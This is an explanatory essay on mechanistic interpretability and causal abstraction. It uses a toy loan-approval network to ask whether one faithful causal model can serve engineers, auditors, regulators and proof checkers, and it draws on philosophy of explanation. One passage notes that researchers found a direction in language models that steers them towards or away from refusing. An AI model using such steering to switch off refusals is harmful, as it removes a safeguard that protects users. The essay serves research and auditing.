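# Can one causal model of a neural network explain it to every audience?

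## One network, four audiences

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic with a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs some task well. Nobody writes down the rules that result, so the people who build a network know how it was trained but not what it learned. Interpretability research tries to find out what it learned, and the mechanistic branch of the field does this by looking inside the network for the computations that produce its outputs.

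Four audiences need an explanation of the network for different purposes. An engineer repairs a fault, an auditor looks for an influence that the law forbids, and a regulator judges a system's general logic. A proof checker, which is a program, verifies a mathematical statement about the network line by line.

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each from others, which lets its user work out what would happen if a variable changed. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the network computes its output as well as the output itself. A single faithful causal model might serve all four audiences, with each answer being a part or a coarser version of that model. But every useful simplification may omit something that another audience needs, in which case we would need several explanations.

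### A network small enough to read

The example here is a tiny network that decides whether to approve loans. Its three inputs are a (adequate income), b (low debt) and c (a flag for certain postcodes), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. It computes m = a + b and approves the loan when 2m + c is at least 3. A table with eight rows can show its decision for every possible input.

| a | b | c | m | 2m + c | Network | "Approve if a and b" |
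|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | approve | approve |

The summary in the last column is right on 6 of the 8 inputs, but it can be right for a much larger share of actual applicants. Suppose that exactly one of a and b is 1 for half of them, and that c is 1 for 4% of them, independently of a and b. The summary fails only when both conditions hold for the same applicant. That happens for 0.5 × 0.04, or 2%, of applicants, so the summary is right for 98%.

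Yet flipping c would change the outcome for half of all applicants, those with exactly one of a and b. About 2% of all applicants have the flag, got the loan and would lose it. The other 48% were refused and would have got the loan with a different postcode. The accuracy figure and the share affected by flipping c differ so much because accuracy is measured on cases that occur, where the flag is rare, while flipping c creates cases that mostly do not occur.

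Flipping c is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the model runs as before. We can also intervene inside a network. An applicant with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 has m = 1, and the network rejects them. If we set m to 2 and change nothing else, the total rises to 4 and the network approves.

Internal interventions matter because matching the outputs is not enough for faithfulness. In a rival account, the network first adds b and c to get k, then approves when a + k is at least 2. This account gives the correct output on all eight rows, but the network never adds debt to postcode, so it has no internal k to change.

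### The complete model that nobody can use

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that determines its value from the others. The simplest intervention replaces one of these mechanisms with a constant. A trained network of any size is already a causal model by this definition. Its variables are its inputs, its outputs and its activations, such as m, which are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Its mechanisms are given by its weights and arithmetic.

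In a language model the arithmetic is longer but no less exact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared running total, the residual stream. Each layer adds two contributions. Its attention module mostly moves information between positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

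h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

so the final state is the encoded input plus everything that every layer has added. Anyone with the weights can compute each term, alter it and run the rest.

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's small-scale variables with perfect precision, and that in an obvious sense they already know all the low-level causal facts about it. People who study the weather or the brain have no such access. But researchers still lack an account of the network that a person can understand. Writers at the Stanford AI Lab note that people look for explanations to answer questions such as whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy, and that going through its operations one by one answers none of these questions.

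The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has taken a similar position on what explanation a company owes an individual. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would give her a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It added that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an answer describes the effect of an intervention, and one could derive it from the complete model without disclosing the model itself.

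Mechanistic researchers try to make the complete model readable by identifying features and circuits. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they each respond to several unrelated concepts, so Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly than a single neuron. Their definition is a geometric structure among the activations, often a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with it. In some language models, researchers have found a direction that steers the model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that finding this direction does not show that it is the only or the whole way the model represents refusal.

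*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of "feature" in this literature: neurons, directions, the units that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts, and the nodes of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that some authors also use it for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. The internal sense is the important one for a causal model, because an intervention must act on something inside the network.

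A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. Some circuits are meant to reproduce a capability across a set of test questions, while others trace how the network reached its answer to one question. In the loan network, the path from a and b through m to the decision is a circuit. If we cut the connection from c, so that it contributes 0, what remains approves exactly when a and b are both 1, so it implements the same rule as the 98% summary.

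### Four tasks

Job titles only roughly indicate what people need from an explanation. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, above all accuracy and privacy, and their priorities shifted with the situation. They differed on whether current practice serves them, with 53% of builders and 28% of users saying it reflected their needs very well. The survey covered topics such as disclosure labels, documentation and audits, so it bears only indirectly on circuits. Still, it is a reason to define an audience by what its members need to do with an explanation rather than by job title.

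**The engineer** has to change the network. If someone complains that applicants with heavy debts are getting loans, the summary "approve if a and b" doesn't help, because that rule would never produce the fault. The engineer needs the actual weights and threshold to see that either cutting the weight on c from 1 to 0 or raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would make the network follow the summary on all eight inputs. Raising the threshold leaves c in the total, though, so c will matter again if a colleague later lowers the threshold.

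This is why *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) puts technical faithfulness and fine detail first for developers. But Barez and colleagues report that finding and causally validating a mechanism in a large network does not guarantee control over the behaviour. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the one the engineer has disabled.

**The auditor** has to find out whether something forbidden influences decisions. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) explains that US discrimination law, which covers lending, recognises two kinds of harm: deciding on the basis of a protected attribute such as race, and using a neutral-looking process whose results fall unevenly on different groups. Deleting race from the data is not enough, because ZIP codes, surnames or occupations can carry the same information. This is why the auditor is interested in c.

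An auditor can flip c without looking inside the network. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that runs the scoring system twice per decision, the second time with the suspect inputs neutralised, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Every flag comes with a concrete case. But the audit covers only the inputs someone thought to list, and examining the internals might reveal others.

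*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) argues that a changed decision shows reliance on an input but cannot show whether the evidence warrants that much reliance. The auditor would flag postcode's influence even if postcode did predict default, and would still have to decide whether that influence was justified.

The auditor cannot safely use the 98% summary. The danger is familiar from research on "fairwashing", the use of explanations to make a biased system look fair. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a simple stand-in can closely reproduce a model's predictions while appearing fairer than the model, and there are often many stand-ins of similar accuracy that differ in how fair they look.

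**The regulator** has to judge the system as a whole. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classifies credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. Providers of such systems must therefore supply the technical documentation described in the Commission's *Annex IV* text, including the system's "general logic", the main design decisions and the reasons for them, and how much the various parameters matter. These rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry association.

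For the loan network, a fair statement of the general logic might be: "The system approves applicants with adequate income and low debt, refuses those with neither, and decides the rest by the postcode flag." This statement leaves out the network's weights, which the regulator does not need. The documentation also has to cover training data, testing, human oversight and much else that no causal model of the network contains.

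**The proof checker** takes a precise statement about a precisely defined object, together with a proof, and verifies each step to decide whether to accept the proof. One such statement is that the loan network approves everyone with a = b = 1. The proof is that m is 2 and c is at least 0, so the total is at least 4, which exceeds 3. The checker doesn't need to know that c stands for a postcode, although that is why c matters to the auditor.

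With eight inputs, a program could try them all. On larger networks, an explanation can make a proof shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations to prove such bounds for small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and found that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

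The checker also needs to know exactly which version of the network the theorem describes. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean*, which presents a system for defining and verifying networks in the proof language Lean, that one can prove a property of one version of a network while the deployed system runs another. Converting a file between formats or rounding numbers differently can make the two versions differ.

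### What "incompatible" can mean

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, hold that whether someone understands a thing well enough depends on who they are, what the thing is and why they need to understand it, but the truth about it is the same for everyone. Explanations for different audiences may therefore differ without any of them being false. Calling two explanations incompatible can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

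Sometimes they mean only that the accounts differ. "The rule 'approve if a and b' is right for 98% of applicants" and "flipping the postcode flag would change the outcome for half of them" sound like opposing verdicts on the lender. Both follow from one model, 2m + c ≥ 3, together with the facts about who applies. (The network alone fixes neither percentage. With a different mix of applicants both would move.)

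Sometimes the accounts contradict each other if both are read literally. "The network approves exactly those applicants with adequate income and low debt" is false if the auditor is right, because an applicant with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 gets the loan. Adding "in 98% of cases" makes the sentence true. Other contradictions are harder to resolve. In one account the network adds income to debt first, and in another it adds debt to postcode first. Both accounts fit every row of the table, so no percentage distinguishes them, but they cannot both be right about the steps inside this network.

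Sometimes the accounts are all true, but nobody could use a model that combined them. The loan network avoids this problem because its full model is just two short formulas. In a large network, the engineer may need thousands of features, the auditor may need to know what happens on inputs that no test has covered, and the proof checker needs exact arithmetic throughout. The weights imply all of this, but the smallest model that keeps every distinction these audiences rely on might be almost as hard to read as the weights. That matters less for a program, which can work through a model too complex for a regulator to follow.

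### The two main views

According to the single-model view, one faithful causal model can supply the explanations that all audiences need, though no audience has to read all of it. The engineer takes the weights and the threshold from the loan model, the auditor takes the route from c to the decision, the regulator takes a coarser statement in words, and the proof checker takes an inequality. For networks too large to read this way, the view relies on causal abstraction, the relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one when matching interventions on both give matching results. Geiger and colleagues propose it as a common language for the field's many methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a related position, mechanistic realism, which holds that a network implements one particular algorithm. The single-model view does not require a single algorithm,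 because one detailed model may have several correct coarser versions.

According to the pluralist view, different purposes need different explanations, and no single usable model can replace them. Williams and colleagues challenge the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts whatever one wants to explain, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. The idea has older roots in the philosophy of science. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) sets out the pragmatist position that an explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, so no explanation is ideal in all contexts. A pluralist can grant that the weights settle every causal question about the network, since the disagreement is over what people can use. A pluralist can also accept causal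 abstraction, which Williams and colleagues cite in support of their view because it allows high-level and low-level descriptions of one network to serve different goals.

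## The single-model view in philosophy: a complete causal account from which each listener takes a part

Philosophers developed the single-model view as an account of explanation in general, well before anyone needed to explain a neural network. They held that the full causal story behind an event is the same for everyone, and that a person explaining the event gives each listener the part they need.

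### The full story and the part people tell

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, started from a problem about short answers to why-questions. If someone asks why a Geiger counter is clicking, "because that rock contains uranium" seems a good explanation. But according to Carl Hempel's theory, which dominated the field at the time, an explanation was an argument that derived the event from laws of nature, and this answer mentions none.

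Railton imagined a complete account, which he called the ideal explanatory text. For the clicking, it would cover the radioactivity of uranium, alpha-decay, the mechanics of Geiger counters and much else. The ideal text for any event with causes describes every cause and link in the network leading up to it, explains the mechanisms involved and derives the relevant laws. It covers every level of description, from physics upwards. The text might be infinite, and nobody will ever write one. Railton argues that scientists want to be able to fill in any part of it, and they divide the work between them. A cosmologist may care how the reagents in a laboratory came into being, even if the chemist using them does not.

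A short answer then explains by giving information about the ideal text. It explains to the extent that someone who hears it can answer questions about the text that they couldn't answer before, so explaining is a matter of degree. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" gives a little information, since it rules out a collision with another particle. Suppose that a herbicide leaves a milkweed plant with a 5% chance of lasting the day, and the plant survives. Citing the herbicide and the 5% chance gives more information, because it includes both a factor and an exact probability. Railton admits that he has no worked-out theory of this kind of information, and his definition has at least one silly consequence, which is that learning that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long would count as a very slight explanation.

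A coarse statement can also carry information about the ideal text. In classical physics, the ideal text for a gas's present state would trace the definite path of every molecule. Physicists instead explain why gases settle into equilibrium by showing that nearly every starting arrangement of the molecules leads there. This explanation describes no particular path, but it tells us that the outcome hardly depends on the details. Railton compares it to learning that a world war would have broken out even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo. The single-model view depends on this point because a regulator's summary of a network leaves out nearly all the detail. If Railton is right, the summary can still give information about the same model that the engineer uses.

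Lewis's *Causal Explanation* argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, a car crashes because the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Each of these causes had its own causes, which are also causes of the crash. If one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's bad upbringing, Lewis thinks they may agree about the causal history and disagree only about which part of it matters most for some purpose. A complete explanation would give the whole causal history, and every actual explanation gives part of it.

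Information about a causal history need not name a cause. If a CIA man was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, the answer "just coincidence" explains his presence by ruling out a plot in the recent causal history. The information can also concern a kind of event rather than a single one. Lewis says that to explain why struck matches light in general is to describe what the causal histories of such lightings have in common. Most questions about a neural network are general in this way. An auditor, for example, wants to know how the system treats applicants, not only how it treated one of them.

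Lewis also gives a rule for choosing which part of the history to give when someone asks why one thing happened rather than another. The answer should say how the actual history differs from the history the alternative would have had. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would have been a cause of a visit to Oxford too, so it doesn't answer the question.

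Apart from that, Lewis thinks there is little to say about audiences that is specific to explanation. He lists seven ways to explain badly. The information may be false, too limited, or right only by luck. The listener may already know it or may want a different kind. The listener may also be unable to absorb it or may not believe it, or may start with a mistaken belief that the explainer fails to correct. He points out that all of these faults could equally spoil a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network, which is the same for every passenger even though they need different directions.

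### What the world settles and what the listener settles

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, gives the main reason for keeping the explanatory facts separate from the audience. He imagines a lecturer, Jon, teaching students about the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. Jon's lecture could be accurate and leave everyone confused, or it could be clear, organised and completely false. If Jon says that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, his students may understand him and repeat the claim correctly in the exam, but they still have no idea why nerve cells fire. A flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane produces the pulse, and it did so before anyone knew about it.

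Craver quotes Wesley Salmon, who wrote in 1989 that explanations in this sense "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Michael Strevens wrote in 2008 that a philosopher of explanation studies the conventions of communication as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion, to see the stars more clearly (quoted in Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*).

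This view seems right about truth, since an explanation of a neural network that satisfies a regulator may still be false, and whether it is depends only on the network. But Craver grants that the real structures are often too complex to communicate directly, and that they are no guide to organising a lecture or building a usable model. He regards these matters as "downstream" of his own question, though they are a large part of the problem for someone who has to give four audiences different answers.

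### Does the complete text do any work?

In *Pragmatics of explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected that this theory put no limit on what could count as relevant, so an astrologer could explain the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the planets. Salmon hoped that Railton's ideal text would repair this rival theory by excluding such answers, because the text contains only factors that really are relevant.

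Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that adding the ideal text changes nothing in practice. They point out that van Fraassen already limits explanations to factors that accepted science treats as relevant, so he would reject the astrologer's explanation too. And nobody can consult the ideal text, so we can only use our best current theories to decide whether a why-question deserves an answer, what the answer is and how good it is.

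They illustrate this with three people discussing a study of smoking. Bill asks why one person in a group developed lung cancer when the others did not. Jane, who accepts a medical theory in which smoking matters, answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick thinks smoking is irrelevant. He has the right to dismiss the question if he justifiably holds a scientific theory in which smoking plays no part, but not if he got his view from a tarot reader.

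But if Dick's theory is respectable and wrong, he may reasonably dismiss the question even though smoking caused the cancer all along. Railton insists on this difference in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*. A theory that omits a variable that matters is wrong about why the system behaves as it does, even before anyone notices. Lloyd and Anderson could answer that scientists will drop Dick's theory when they find a better one, and that "wrong all along" adds only a metaphysical interpretation. I think this answer holds up for the three activities they consider.

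A better reply is that, besides those three things, explainers also decide what to investigate next. Railton originally described the ideal text as what a research programme tries to discover. In the later paper he argues that beliefs about things nobody has observed affect which hypotheses scientists formulate and which experiments they fund. Scientists who believed only in regularities among actual observations would have little reason to fund an experiment whose design assumes that an unobserved quantity has a definite value. Railton concedes that we can't know how science would have gone if scientists had been so cautious. Still, a researcher who thinks the current account is only part of a fuller one has a reason to keep looking after everyone's questions have acceptable answers.

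Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, suggests combining the two theories by counting an everyday answer as good if it gives information about the ideal answer to the same question. Van Fraassen tells a story in which the length of a tower's shadow explains the tower's height, because the builder wanted a shadow of that length. Kitcher replies that the ideal answer includes the builder's plans, and that mentioning the shadow helps because it tells us about those plans. Calculating the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun gives the right number but does not explain the height. The proposal still needs an account of which factors are really relevant, which Kitcher regards as the central unsolved task.

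Neural networks weaken Lloyd and Anderson's argument. It depends on the premise that we can access the ideal text only through theories, but a network's weights give us the low-level part of that text directly. They don't give us the higher levels, though. Researchers still have to use theories that may be wrong to work out which patterns of activation amount to a concept and which concepts matter.

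### Choosing what to say

Harding and colleagues accept that explanations convey causal facts, but they think philosophers have paid too little attention to how explanations do this. Their procedure for choosing what to say begins with a structural causal model. In such a model, some variables take their values from outside the model, and the model computes the rest. It also assigns probabilities to the outside values.

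In their main example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she replies, "I was just in Rome!" Let A be 1 if Alice was in Rome, B be 1 if Rome was sunny, and C be 1 if she went to a tanning salon. Then E, which is 1 if she is tanned, follows the rule

E = max(C, min(A, B)).

She is tanned if she went to a salon, or if she was in Rome and it was sunny. Bob knows this rule and can see the tan, but he doesn't know which of five situations produced it. The model represents his knowledge as the set of all five.

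| Situation | In Rome (A) | Sunny in Rome (B) | Salon (C) | Was being in Rome a cause of the tan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Alice's answer leaves only situations 4 and 5. In situation 2 she was in Rome, but it rained, so Rome didn't cause the tan. Bob therefore learns that Rome was sunny, although Alice never mentioned the weather.

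Alice chooses her answer by considering how each possible reply would change Bob's beliefs, what he would then do, and how well that would turn out for him. She also considers the effort involved, since a long or obscure reply is harder to give and to follow. Bob can then reason about why she chose those words. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie is cross with Bob, who was late to meet him and forgot his birthday last week. Bob already knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but it still helps him to hear Alice say "Because you were late." He can infer that the birthday didn't matter, since she would have mentioned it if it had.

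The value of an explanation m is the improvement it makes in what the listener does:

Goodness(m) = Σ π(a | m) · R(a) − Σ π₀(a) · R(a).

Both sums run over the actions a available to the listener. π(a | m) is the probability that he takes action a after hearing m, π₀(a) is the probability that he takes it without an explanation, and R(a) is how well the action turns out in the actual situation.

Suppose situation 4 is the true one and Bob thinks all five are equally likely. He could fly to Rome this weekend, and the weather there won't change. The trip is worth 1 to him if Rome is sunny and −2 if it isn't, and staying at home is worth 0. Rome is sunny in three of his five situations, so the trip's expected value is (3 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 5 = −0.2. Without an explanation, he stays at home. After Alice's reply he knows that Rome is sunny, so he flies and gets 1. The goodness of the explanation is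 1 − 0 = 1.

Suppose that Carol has the same choice and the same preferences, but has seen the weather report. Only situations 3, 4 and 5 are possible for her, and Rome is sunny in all of them. Carol learns that Alice was in Rome, but she would fly with or without hearing this, so the goodness is 1 − 1 = 0. The causal model and Alice's words are the same in both cases, and the difference in value comes entirely from what the listener already knew.

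Under the same procedure, the cause a speaker cites can depend on what the listener already knows. In another example, a house burned down because it had a thatched roof and there was a drought, and both were necessary for the fire. Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof and whether to move away from the drought. If he knows nothing about what caused the fire, the roof and the drought are equally useful for him to hear about. If he already knows that the drought was a cause, it is more useful for Alice to mention the roof.

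The listener's decision can also determine how much detail to give. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it's scarlet" is true, but someone buying targets might conclude that crimson ones won't work. "Because it's red" is less specific but more useful to the buyer. The single-model view needs coarser statements of this kind.

Often the speaker won't know what the listener has to decide, as when a company publishes public documentation. Harding and colleagues suggest that the speaker should then help the listener find a variable that controls the outcome. Suppose there is a drought 80% of the time, 10% of houses have thatched roofs, and a fire needs both. Changing the roof changes the outcome whenever there is a drought, or 80% of the time, while changing the drought changes it only for the 10% of houses with thatched roofs. So the speaker should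 cite the roof, the rarer cause. If either cause were enough by itself, changing the roof would change the outcome 20% of the time and changing the drought would change it 90% of the time, so the speaker should cite the drought. Psychologists have found that people choose causes in roughly this way.

Harding and colleagues use their account to respond to an example that van Fraassen took from N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that these explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues reply that all four people are citing parts of "a single larger causal model", and that what each should cite depends on who is listening. If the doctor had seen the crash and a court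 asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's internal injuries would be no use.

This paper gives the clearest statement of the single-model view in the philosophical literature discussed here, along with a method. But it describes its examples as toy cases, and the method starts with a speaker who already knows the true model. The company that publishes a neural network's documentation knows the network's weights but may not know which higher-level description of them is true.

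### When listeners think in different variables

The procedure also assumes that the listener, Bob, knows what the variables are, even if he is unsure how they are related. This assumption comes from an analysis by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who represented a person's knowledge as a set of possible causal models and supposed, for simplicity, that all of them have the same variables. Harding and colleagues build on this analysis and drop several of its other requirements, such as the rule that an explanation must contain no unnecessary parts, but they explicitly keep this assumption.

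Suppose instead that Bob has never heard of tanning salons. His model has no C, and its rule is E = min(A, B). When he sees the tan, he concludes that Alice was in Rome and that it was sunny. If she got the tan at a salon, he is certain of something false. "I went to a salon" would correct him, but it isn't true in any situation he considers possible. Calculating his new beliefs would mean dividing by zero, so the formula gives no value for the explanation he needs most. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce new variables, and they leave this to future work.

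Railton makes a similar assumption. He measures explanatory information in what he calls a standard context, where the listener understands every concept in the ideal text and is ignorant only of its structure and details. That assumption may be reasonable for two physicists, but an engineer, an auditor and a regulator are less likely to share all their concepts.

Sometimes a definition is enough to put a model in the listener's terms. If the model distinguishes scarlet from crimson and the listener thinks in terms of red, the speaker can define red as "scarlet or crimson" and use the same model.

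In other cases the listener's concept refers to something outside the model. An auditor may ask whether a loan network disadvantages people of a particular race when the network has only a postcode flag. Answering this requires facts about who lives where. Railton's text would contain those facts, because it includes causes as far back as they go. A causal model of the network alone doesn't contain them, however faithful it is, so a single model that could serve every audience would have to cover more than the network.

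The most difficult case is a concept that groups together things the model has to distinguish. A listener might think of targets only as bright or dull, and count both scarlet and blue as bright. "Bright" is easy to define in the model's terms, but the question "would the pigeon peck if the target were bright?" has no single answer, because the pigeon would peck at a scarlet target and ignore a blue one. The speaker can teach the listener a better concept, or can say how often the pigeon pecks at bright targets, which depends on which targets people show it.

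Railton defined his ideal text to cover every level of description, so he didn't need a test for which higher-level concepts fit the underlying causes. Someone who starts from a network's weights needs such a test, because concepts like "bright" and "red" are equally easy to define over the activations.

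## Causal abstraction: when a simpler model is faithful to a network

The pigeon pecks at red targets and ignores blue ones, so a good test of higher-level concepts should accept "red" and reject "bright". The theory of causal abstraction provides such a test. Geiger and colleagues developed a version of the theory for neural networks, which lets researchers check the single-model view.

### The matching condition

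The definition uses two maps. The state map, τ, converts a complete set of values in the network into values for the simpler model's variables. The intervention map, ω, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network after i) = simpler model after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. For the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it and then simplify the result. For the right-hand side, we simplify the intervention and then run the simpler model. Both routes must give the same values.

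In the most common form of the theory, each variable in the simpler model stands for its own group of network variables. The groups can't overlap, and the simpler model leaves out any network variables outside them. To intervene on one of the simpler model's variables, we set every network variable in its group.

The loan network computes m = a + b and approves when 2m + c is at least 3. A simpler "counting model" keeps a, b, c and m but drops the weights, the total and the threshold. It approves if m is 2, refuses if m is 0, and approves if m is 1 only when the postcode flag c is 1. For the applicant with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, setting m to 2 makes both models approve. Their decisions match for all six combinations of m and c, so the counting model is an exact abstraction of the network. Written out in words, it is the statement of general logic that would suit the regulator.

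An "M model" has one internal variable, M, which is true when m = 2. It approves exactly when M is true and ignores c. If an applicant has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and we set m to 1, the network's total is 3, so it approves. The M model refuses because M is false when m is 1. This one mismatch is enough to show that the M model is not an exact abstraction.

Geiger and colleagues prove that we can build any simplification of this kind from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. We can safely drop an internal variable if we connect its causes directly to its effects. We can merge values only if the rest of the network responds to them in the same way. For example, we can merge "adequate income only" with "low debt only", since m is 1 for both. We can't merge m = 0 with m = 1, because the network responds to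 them differently when the flag is 1. "Bright" fails because it merges scarlet with blue, and the network responds differently to those too.

The condition also rules out the rival account of the loan network, in which the network first adds b and c to get k. For an applicant who has only adequate income and one who has only low debt, both without the flag, the network computes the same values, m = 1 and a total of 2. But k would be 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, so nothing the network computes on the way to its decision can stand for k.

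### Degrees of faithfulness

An exact match is hard to achieve with a large network, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. It requires choosing how to score the difference between the two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the scores into one number.

They give the example of a model that can only add multiples of ten. To use it for ordinary addition, we first round each number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model is wrong by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Its average error is therefore 4.5, while its worst error is 10. Which error matters depends on what the user is doing. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some inputs, while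 a looser one will do for others.

### Swapping values between two applicants

Testing a simpler model against a network requires interventions that mean the same thing in both. An interchange intervention meets this requirement by setting an internal variable to the value it takes on another input. We run the network on one input and record the variable's value, then run it on a different input with the recorded value substituted. We do the same with the corresponding variable in the simpler model and compare the two models' outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests where the outputs agree.

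Suppose the first applicant has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the second has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. With the second applicant's m, which is 1, and the first applicant's flag, the network's total is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and it approves. The second applicant's M is false, so the M model refuses and the test fails. If the second applicant had both adequate income and low debt, m would be 2, M would be true and both models would approve.

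There are 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs of inputs. The outputs disagree only when the second applicant has m = 1 and the first has the flag. Four of the eight inputs have m = 1 and four have the flag, so 4 × 4 = 16 pairs fail. The accuracy is 48/64, or 75%.

Real applicants, though, are not spread evenly over the eight inputs. In the population described earlier, half have m = 1 and 4% have the flag. If we draw both applicants from that population, the outputs disagree in 0.5 × 0.04 = 2% of pairs, so the accuracy is 98%. We can also weight the tests to suit an auditor by flipping the first applicant's flag before each test. Then 96% of first applicants have the flag, so 48% of tests fail and the accuracy drops to 52%, even though the M model ignores the flag and so should do equally well after the flip.

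| Which pairs count | M model | Counting model |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 pairs equally | 75% | 100% |
| Pairs drawn from the population | 98% | 100% |
| Same, with the first applicant's flag flipped | 52% | 100% |

The network and the M model are the same in every row, so an accuracy score means little without a description of the cases used to calculate it. The counting model scores 100% on any set of cases because the decision depends only on m and c, and the model keeps both. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) describes a stricter definition that uses this idea, from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. They noticed that an unlucky choice of probabilities can hide a mismatch between mechanisms, so their definition requires the simpler model to match for every choice of probabilities.

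Swapping values can reveal errors that ordinary accuracy misses. The M model's ordinary accuracy on this population is also 98%, but the two figures match only because the flag is independent of income and debt here. Suppose instead that the same 4% of applicants have the flag, but all of them meet both requirements or neither. The M model would then be right about every actual applicant. An interchange test would still fail 2% of the time, because it can combine one applicant's m = 1 with another's flag, which shows that the flag can matter even though it had never changed a decision.

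### Tests on larger systems

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. Replacing one intermediate result with its value from another input gives 81², or 6,561, combinations for each of the two results. Replacing both with values from separate inputs gives 81³, or 531,441. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree every time.

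The algorithm is harder to find in a trained network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report that researchers looked in a trained network for groups of neurons matching the two intermediate results and found none. They found the algorithm only after rotating one layer's coordinates, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of many neurons. A rotation is a modest change of description, but if researchers allow much more complicated changes, almost any algorithm can pass the test.

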